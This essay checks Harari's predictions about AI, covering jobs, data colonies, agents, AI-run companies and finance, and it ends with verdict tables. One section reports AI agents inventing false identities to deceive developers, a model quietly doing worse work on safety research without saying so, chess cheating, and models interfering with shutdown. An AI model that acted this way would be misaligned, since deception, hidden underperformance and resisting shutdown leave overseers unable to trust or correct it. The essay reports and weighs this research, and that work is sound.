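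The official category closest to Harari's useless class is "discouraged workers", people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 328,000 of them in November, equal to about 0.2% of the labour force and 120,000 fewer than a month earlier. If a useless class is forming in the United States, either it is still very small or these statistics don't measure it.

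Layoffs attributed to AI are also a small share of the total. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such corporate layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers normally dismiss more than 1.5 million. The count omits jobs lost when firms stop hiring, and it includes cuts that firms blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Goldman separately estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

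The same economists found that construction employment linked to data centres had risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. That is 111,000 more than the number of announced dismissals, but the difference doesn't measure net jobs created by AI, because the dismissals are a count of announcements and the construction figure estimates a deviation from a trend. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished.

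### How capability can outrun job loss

Employment figures show surprisingly little disruption given how fast AI has improved. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months.

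A score of 41% does not mean 41% fewer jobs, because someone has to find out which projects the AI got wrong. If a person takes a tenth of the usual time to check each project and redoes the failed 59% from scratch, the average project takes 0.10 + 0.59 = 0.69 of the old working time, a saving of 31%. The effect on jobs then depends on how many projects clients order, which cannot be predicted from the index. If lower prices lead them to order 45% more, the firm needs as many people as before, since 1.45 × 0.69 is about 1. If they order no more than they used to, almost a third of the work disappears.

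Most firms have also been slow to adopt AI. Only 25% of American workplaces use it, according to the Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg cites, and SIEPR finds that even those tend to use it for one or two functions or only occasionally. Companies bought personal computers in the 1980s, but large productivity gains came only in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work around the machines.

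Employers may also be postponing layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the present market, in which firms do little hiring or firing, to last another year. Goldman also thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers, and finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The next recession will therefore be a much better test of Harari's warning than the past four years.

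### Ren Zhengfei's reply

Ren Zhengfei, who shared the stage with Harari in 2020, was more hopeful. According to the World Economic Forum's report of the session, he said that people had also feared the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and that those fears had gradually faded. Harari had made much the same point in 2018, when he told the panel on work that the old fear of machines making people irrelevant had been like crying wolf, and that when the wolf finally came it wasn't so terrible.

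Ren is right about the long run, but gradual change can still bring a great deal of hardship. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Many hand weavers never recovered their incomes, and a fifty-year-old driver who loses his job cannot wait two generations for wages to catch up.

The disagreement is about whether people will always find something they can do better or more cheaply than machines. A power loom could only weave, so displaced weavers' children could move into office work. Harari claims that AI will also become able to do the work in each new occupation people move into. The employment figures so far support Ren, but the Remote Labor Index has risen, as one would expect early on if Harari were right.

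### Are a few hubs taking the wealth?

Harari applied a similar argument to countries. Britain, Japan and a few others industrialised first and then conquered much of the world. He said in 2020 that unless governments act to share AI's benefits, a few high-tech hubs will probably become immensely rich while other countries "either go bankrupt or become exploited data-colonies". In the session with Ren, he said the AI arms race might create such colonies "very soon", according to The Jerusalem Post's *The human mind is in danger of being hacked*.

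Computing power is concentrated in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset in March 2025 and China had 15%. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. Money is also going to the United States, where investment in AI hardware is running $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of the country's output, according to Lichtenberg.

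But some of that money goes abroad. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips. Most countries still get little of it, so Harari is right that the money is concentrated in a few hubs. He has been wrong so far about the other countries, which have not gone bankrupt for lack of large AI industries.

### Cheaper in California than in Mexico?

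Harari also asked how poorer countries would cope if Californian factories could make cars and textiles for less than Mexican ones. In this scenario, robots remove the advantage of low wages, so factories move back to rich countries.

Trade has moved the other way. US goods imports from Mexico rose from about $325 billion in 2020 to about $506 billion in 2024. Mexico built about 4 million cars and light trucks in 2024, slightly more than before the pandemic. California has one large car factory, Tesla's in Fremont, which can build about 650,000 a year. Mexico has even profited from the AI boom. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced a huge plant there to assemble Nvidia's AI hardware.

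Later figures are harder to interpret. In April 2025 the United States imposed a 25% tariff on imported cars, with a reduction for American parts in cars from Mexico. If carmakers now move production north, the tariff is a more likely reason than robots.

Harari's argument also has a gap, because a carmaker can install the same robots in Mexico, where land and the remaining workers cost less. Automation favours California only if Mexico cannot get the machines or the engineers to run them, or if wages become such a small part of the cost that being close to customers matters more. Harari didn't explain why either would happen.

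### A file on every politician

Harari's most specific claim about data colonies is that by January 2040 somebody in San Francisco or Beijing might hold complete files on a country's elite.

Governments were collecting such material before Harari spoke. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The background-check forms include questions about debts, drug use and mental health treatment. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several US phone companies. The hackers reportedly targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

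These cases make the data collection plausible, but they count against the rest of the claim. The victim had more computing power than any other country, and it did not become anyone's colony. Someone who holds secrets can blackmail individuals, but that is much less than controlling a state with elections, courts and rival parties.

The US government has since acted on this danger. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans or restricts the transfer of large sets of Americans' sensitive data by companies to China, Russia and four other countries. It applies to most kinds of human genetic data when a set covers more than 100 people, and to health records when a set covers more than 10,000. The rule cannot stop hackers, and it does not protect people in smaller countries whose data is held by American or Chinese companies.

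Those countries may have more to fear from losing access to a service than from having their secrets exposed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Several European institutions nonetheless began looking for alternatives to American software.

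### Models anyone can download

Harari's warning about data colonies assumes that the hubs keep AI to themselves. Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have instead released powerful language models that anyone can download. A hospital in Kenya can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to China, and the developer cannot switch it off. The companies' own apps, however, send what people type to the companies' servers.

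The availability of downloadable models is good evidence against the idea that most countries must trade their data for access to AI, but weaker evidence against the concentration of wealth. Running a large model requires expensive chips, the best downloadable models are some months behind the best American ones, and their developers could stop releasing new versions. A country that relies on these models is still dependent, though less severely than Harari described.

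### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automation will "soon" eliminate millions upon millions of jobs | Too vague to score | "Soon" sets no deadline, and losses on this scale have not appeared in US data |
| Self-driving vehicles push truck drivers out while software offers new jobs | Failed | AI reached software first, and beginners' jobs there have become scarcer |
| People must reinvent themselves every ten years | Not yet due | The first ten years end in January 2028 |
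| Those who cannot keep retraining form a useless class | Too vague to score | Harari gave no date and no size |
| AI wealth gathers in a few hubs while other countries go bankrupt or become data colonies | Partly true | Computing power is concentrated, but the ruin of other countries has not followed |
| Cars and textiles become cheaper to make in California than in Mexico | Too vague to score | Harari gave no date; trade has so far moved the other way |
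| A foreign power holds complete files on a country's elite and may control it | Not yet due | The deadline is January 2040 |

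## AI agents and the institutions made of words

In his 2020 speech, Harari expected dictators, companies and foreign powers to use AI against everyone else. He set aside the science-fiction scenario of rebelling robots because he thought "far more primitive AI" was enough to upset the world. He did not mention machines that write or talk, and ChatGPT was still almost three years away. By 2026, he was warning that AI itself could do harm.

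### From the body to language

Harari set out the new argument in an April 2023 essay for *The Economist*. He wrote that human rights, gods and money exist only because people tell stories and write laws about them. A machine that tells stories and writes laws better than the average person could therefore change a society without reading anyone's brain. The argument no longer relied on biology, one of the three terms in his 2020 equation.

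His book *Nexus* (2024) added the idea that AI is an agent. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, Harari contrasted AI with the printing press, whose owner decides what to print. He also warned dictators that bringing AI into their governments would give them the kind of subordinate they should fear. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, he said, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

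At Davos in 2026, Harari combined the ideas that AI makes its own decisions and that it is mastering language. He argued that AI will therefore take over law, books and religion, because they consist of language. He expects it to take over finance too.

Harari sensibly changed his argument once machines could write, but he has also kept his earlier warning about "hacking humans". In August 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI companions will learn how to influence a user's emotions from hours of daily conversation, according to 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. This version of the warning replaces sensors with chat, and it fits the evidence on how machines learn about people better than his version about bracelets did.

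### Tools and agents

At Davos, Harari compared AI to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), an interview for *El País*, includes the more realistic example of an armed drone whose software chooses which building to hit.

The difference between a tool and an agent is a matter of degree. In the same interview, Harari cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a Go champion in 2016, because it invented a new way to play. But AlphaGo could not decide to play chess instead. Today's agents have far more freedom, since they operate other software and may work for hours or days, although people still choose the goal and decide which accounts and tools the agents can use.

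That freedom has caused new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it added monitoring and gave users more control. Nobody has to monitor a knife this way, so Harari's distinction is real, but OpenAI was still able to stop the model's use.

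### Lying and the will to survive

Harari also said at Davos that AIs have already learned to lie and that agents "can acquire the will to survive". The evidence for lying is much stronger.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts wrote for governments, concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. More troubling evidence came in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had invented false identities to deceive software developers during cybersecurity tasks, according to 凤凰网.

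*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a subtler kind of dishonesty that OpenAI found in its own model, GPT-6 Astra. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as making AI more capable, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right.

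*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) had urged caution about research of this kind. It compares this research with the 1970s experiments in teaching apes sign language, when researchers overestimated what the animals could do. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the projects, later studied the recordings and concluded that his chimpanzee had mostly been responding to its teachers' cues. The paper argues that studies of AI "scheming" have the same weaknesses: they rely too much on anecdotes, use too few control conditions and too readily read human motives into the results.

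The criticism works well against a single alarming transcript from a staged test, but less well against OpenAI's result, because the matched tasks serve as a control and staff had first noticed the behaviour in ordinary work. Still, neither finding shows a will to survive, since doing poor work because of ethical doubts does nothing to keep a model running.

In *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), *Internazionale*'s translation of his *Financial Times* article, Harari cites a Palisade Research experiment in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek often cheated at chess when they were losing. But the researchers had told the models to win, so the cheating served a goal people had set.

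Palisade's experiments on shutdown are closer to what Harari means. In 2025 Palisade reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them finishing a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared in their version once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. Palisade then reported that several models sometimes resisted even under explicit instructions. The dispute is hard to settle with this design, because a model might resist shutdown only to finish its task. A better test would check whether a model tries to keep running when it has nothing left to do.

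Harari argues that AIs have a survival instinct because anything that wants to survive learns to lie. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that anything that lies wants to survive. He said in the same speech that there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, so by "will" he presumably means a pattern of behaviour. The difference between a felt desire and a pattern of behaviour may not matter much to someone whose files an agent has just deleted, but it does matter for Harari's larger story, in which AIs behave like the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, in his telling, came to fight for a British king and then took his country.

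### Does skill with words bring authority?

Harari concludes that if AI becomes better with words than any lawyer or priest, it will "take over" law and religion. That could mean that AI will write most of the words or that it will have the power to decide. The first is already happening in some places. But skill with words alone doesn't show that AI will have the power to decide, because people who write the words often have no authority over them. A judge's clerk may draft the whole ruling, but it becomes law only when the judge signs it.

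Institutions also rest on enforcement, liability and consent. A court order works because officials will seize the property of someone who ignores it. In 2023 a New York judge held two lawyers and their firm liable for a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and fined them $5,000. The following year a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

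In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. But the decree made Rama responsible for the system, so a person kept the legal authority.

Harari gave a good argument against himself in the *Nexus* interview. Nuclear physicists in Iran and Israel, he said, take orders from experts in theology, because people who understand how to hold a society together usually command people who merely know the facts. If so, being cleverer than everyone else is a poor route to power. He could reply that AI is acquiring exactly the theologians' skill. That is a fair answer, but his claim then depends on whether people will believe and obey a machine, and its skill with words doesn't guarantee that they will.

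Irene Tracey raised a related objection on stage at Davos. She said that people still enjoy the Olympics even though machines outrun athletes, so readers may go on preferring human authors. Harari asked whether she would choose a human financial adviser with a moving life story or an AI that gave better advice (transcript in Digital Watch). Harari is right about investors, who mostly care about the return, but Tracey is right about cases such as wanting a priest at a deathbed, where people care who is there.

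### AI immigrants

At Davos, Harari described AIs as immigrants who arrive at the speed of light without visas. He said they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but would take jobs, change the culture and be loyal to a company or government abroad, most probably in the United States or China.

The claim about loyalty has some support. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. An American agency has a stake in that finding, but Chinese law requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

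However, this loyalty is hard to reconcile with Harari's image of AI as a knife that decides for itself. If an AI reliably serves a company in California, the danger is the familiar one of foreign influence. If it has its own aims, it is a problem for the company too. Harari may be right to fear both, but the same AI can't be perfectly loyal and out of control. The immigrant metaphor also makes AI sound harder to keep out than it is. A government can ban an AI service or refuse to buy it, as it can with other imported software, though it will struggle to stop people running downloaded models at home.

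### Companies without humans

Harari most wanted leaders to say whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. Companies already have this status, and New Zealand has given it to a river. But people make the decisions for a river, whereas Harari said AIs would "soon" be able to manage a bank account, sue and run a company by themselves.

Anthropic tried a small version of an AI-run company in 2025, when it let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. Claude sold goods below cost and lost money. An improved version later that year largely stopped the losses, though people still stocked the shelves. Models have improved a lot since then, so the main obstacles to an AI-run company may now be legal.

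In late May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill on companies managed by AI, and Milei and Harari argued publicly over it, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). Milei wrote in the *Financial Times* that these companies could have human shareholders but would not need them. Harari replied that he had never imagined this would happen just four months after his Davos warning. He objected that prison, the punishment executives fear most, means nothing to an AI. Milei had also praised the Dutch East India Company, an early limited company that made Amsterdam rich. Harari pointed out that the company burned down Jayakarta, now Jakarta, and ruled an empire from the city it built there.

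The bill was more modest than either man made it sound. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that it required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. That answers part of Harari's point about prison, since a promoter who could lose everything has a strong reason to supervise the AI. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the country's companies registry, said there was more in the media than in the bill, according to Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told the Senate there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*).

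In August the government retreated, and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that it would rule out fully automated companies and require a responsible person, either a human or another legal person. The second option could leave a gap, because one company could answer for another with no human ultimately responsible unless the law also requires one. In late September the proposal was still a bill, and experts were calling it a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

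Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, by contrast, passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property, managing companies or marrying. Such laws may not cover the case that worries Harari most, because a company run by an AI is still legally a company, and courts routinely recognise companies from other countries. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued about a decade ago that American company law might already let someone put software in control of a company and then leave the company without human members, though other lawyers dispute this.

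Harari told leaders in January 2026 that in ten years it would be too late to decide whether AIs should function as persons in markets, courts and churches. He compared this to social media, where he said bots had operated as persons for at least a decade. But legislatures can act late. Australia began barring children under 16 from major social media platforms in December 2025, long after the platforms had become part of teenagers' lives.

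He makes a better argument in the *Financial Times* article, where he notes that non-human companies could donate to political campaigns. Once they own property, employ voters and pay for elections, they will have the means to defend their status. In August he added that AI will argue persuasively for its own rights, which animals never could, and urged people to resist now. So far the ten years look generous, since Argentina's government took only about three months to back away from full automation.

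### Authors and prophets

Mathematicians are arguing about machine authorship. A November 2026 *Quanta Magazine* article, *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose contributions from AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. AI can evidently do work that deserves credit, but people are still deciding who should get it. Copyright law is more settled in the US, where an appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human.

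Harari also predicted that most of the words in people's minds will soon come from a machine. In an Oxford lecture, he compared this with furniture, which carpenters once made and machines now make, according to InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026). He did not consider machine-made thoughts bad in themselves, but said the danger is that people will identify with them. Nobody can measure how many of the words in people's minds come from machines, but the marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles. It also found that few of these articles ranked well in Google searches, so AI's share of what people read may be smaller.

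Harari said at Davos that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, so an AI that remembers every Jewish book could become its greatest expert. But in a famous story in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer argues with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure, and a voice from heaven declares him right. The others overrule him anyway, because the law "is not in heaven" and the majority decides. By the same reasoning, rabbis could probably overrule an AI, even if it remembered every Jewish book.

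Days after Harari asked what would happen if AIs created a religion, some appeared to create one. In late January 2026, agents on Moltbook, a new social network for AI, began posting scripture for "Crustafarianism", a faith with lobster imagery. One owner said his agent had built the religion while he slept.

People were more involved in this than the early headlines suggested. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the network's 1.5 million registered agents, and that Moltbook could not verify whether an AI had written a post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to separate agents running on a schedule from accounts that people were prompting. None of the six viral episodes Li traced, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Harari imagined a sect that "gains the faith of millions of people", but Crustafarianism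 was mostly a joke that people enjoyed reading about.

### Who understands the money?

Harari predicted in his 2020 speech that nobody would understand the financial system by about 2040, then moved the date to 2036 in his 2026 speech. He again gave a ten-year timeline in an August 2026 interview with *The Economist*. In the part translated into Russian as ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he describes a crash that no human can explain, after which an AI tells governments what to do without giving reasons they can follow. This time he added a condition, saying that AI will win within ten years if companies keep accelerating its development, but that people are still in control and can choose otherwise.

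That condition lets him defend his warning if the deadline passes. He was even less precise in October, when he was asked how much time people have to act and said that nobody has any idea (The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026)).

All these versions need a definition of understanding. Harari put the share of people who understand finance in 2020 at 1%, "to be very generous", but no single person understands every part of it. A workable test is whether investigators can explain a crash afterwards. On 6 May 2010, when computers already did much of the trading, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which centred on one very large automated sale, and economists still argue about it. Harari will be right if a similar crash happens in the 2030s and regulators cannot explain it, even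 with AI helping them.

Harari weakens his case by calling cryptocurrency, in effect, money that AI created. Bitcoin follows fixed rules that a person wrote and anyone can read, so it is a tool by his own definition.

### Decisions handed to algorithms

Harari also said in his 2020 speech that algorithms might come to decide who gets a loan or a job, and whether the central bank raises interest rates. By the *Nexus* interview, he said they were already making the loan and job decisions.

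Harari is right about loans, but American lenders were using automated credit scores by the 1990s, long before his warnings. The lending platform Upstart reported that software handled about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 without human involvement. But Harari was wrong to say that a rejected applicant would always get the answer "the computer says no". US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of automated credit decisions. The reasons may lack detail, but the applicant can challenge them.

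In hiring, software often sorts applications first, and people usually make the final choice. Derek Mobley, an American who says Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, is suing the company for discrimination. In May 2025 a judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim. Workday replies that employers make the decisions, but some applicants may be rejected before any person opens their application.

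Central bankers still set interest rates, and lack of computing power was never the reason. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula that anyone can work out on paper:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its normal capacity. With inflation at 3% and no gap, the formula gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5%. Central banks consult rules like this and then vote, partly because somebody has to answer to the public for the result. A better algorithm would improve the advice, but that reason for voting would remain.

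### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an agent that makes its own decisions | Partly true | Agents choose their own steps, but people usually set the goal and the limits |
| AIs have learned to lie | Came true | Tests and companies' own use have both found deception |
| AI agents can acquire a will to survive | Too vague to score | Wanting to finish a task explains much of the same behaviour |
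| AI will take over everything made of words | Too vague to score | "Take over" could mean writing the words or holding the authority |
| Most words in human minds will "soon" come from a machine | Too vague to score | Harari gave no date, and nobody can count them |
| AI will beat Harari at putting words in order | Not yet due | His range runs from 2028 to 2036 |
| AI immigrants will be loyal to foreign powers | Partly true | Some Chinese models repeat their government's line |
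| AIs will "soon" manage money, sue and run companies without humans | Partly true | One has run a small shop with human help |
| By 2036 it will be too late to decide on AI persons | Not yet due | The deadline is January 2036, and Argentina has already retreated once |
| No human will understand finance | Not yet due | The deadlines are 2036 and about 2040 |
| Algorithms decide on loans | Came true | They often do, and some did before 2020 |
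| Algorithms decide whom to hire | Partly true | They screen applicants, but people usually make the final choice |
| Algorithms decide interest rates | Too vague to score | Central bankers still vote, and "not-so-distant" sets no deadline |
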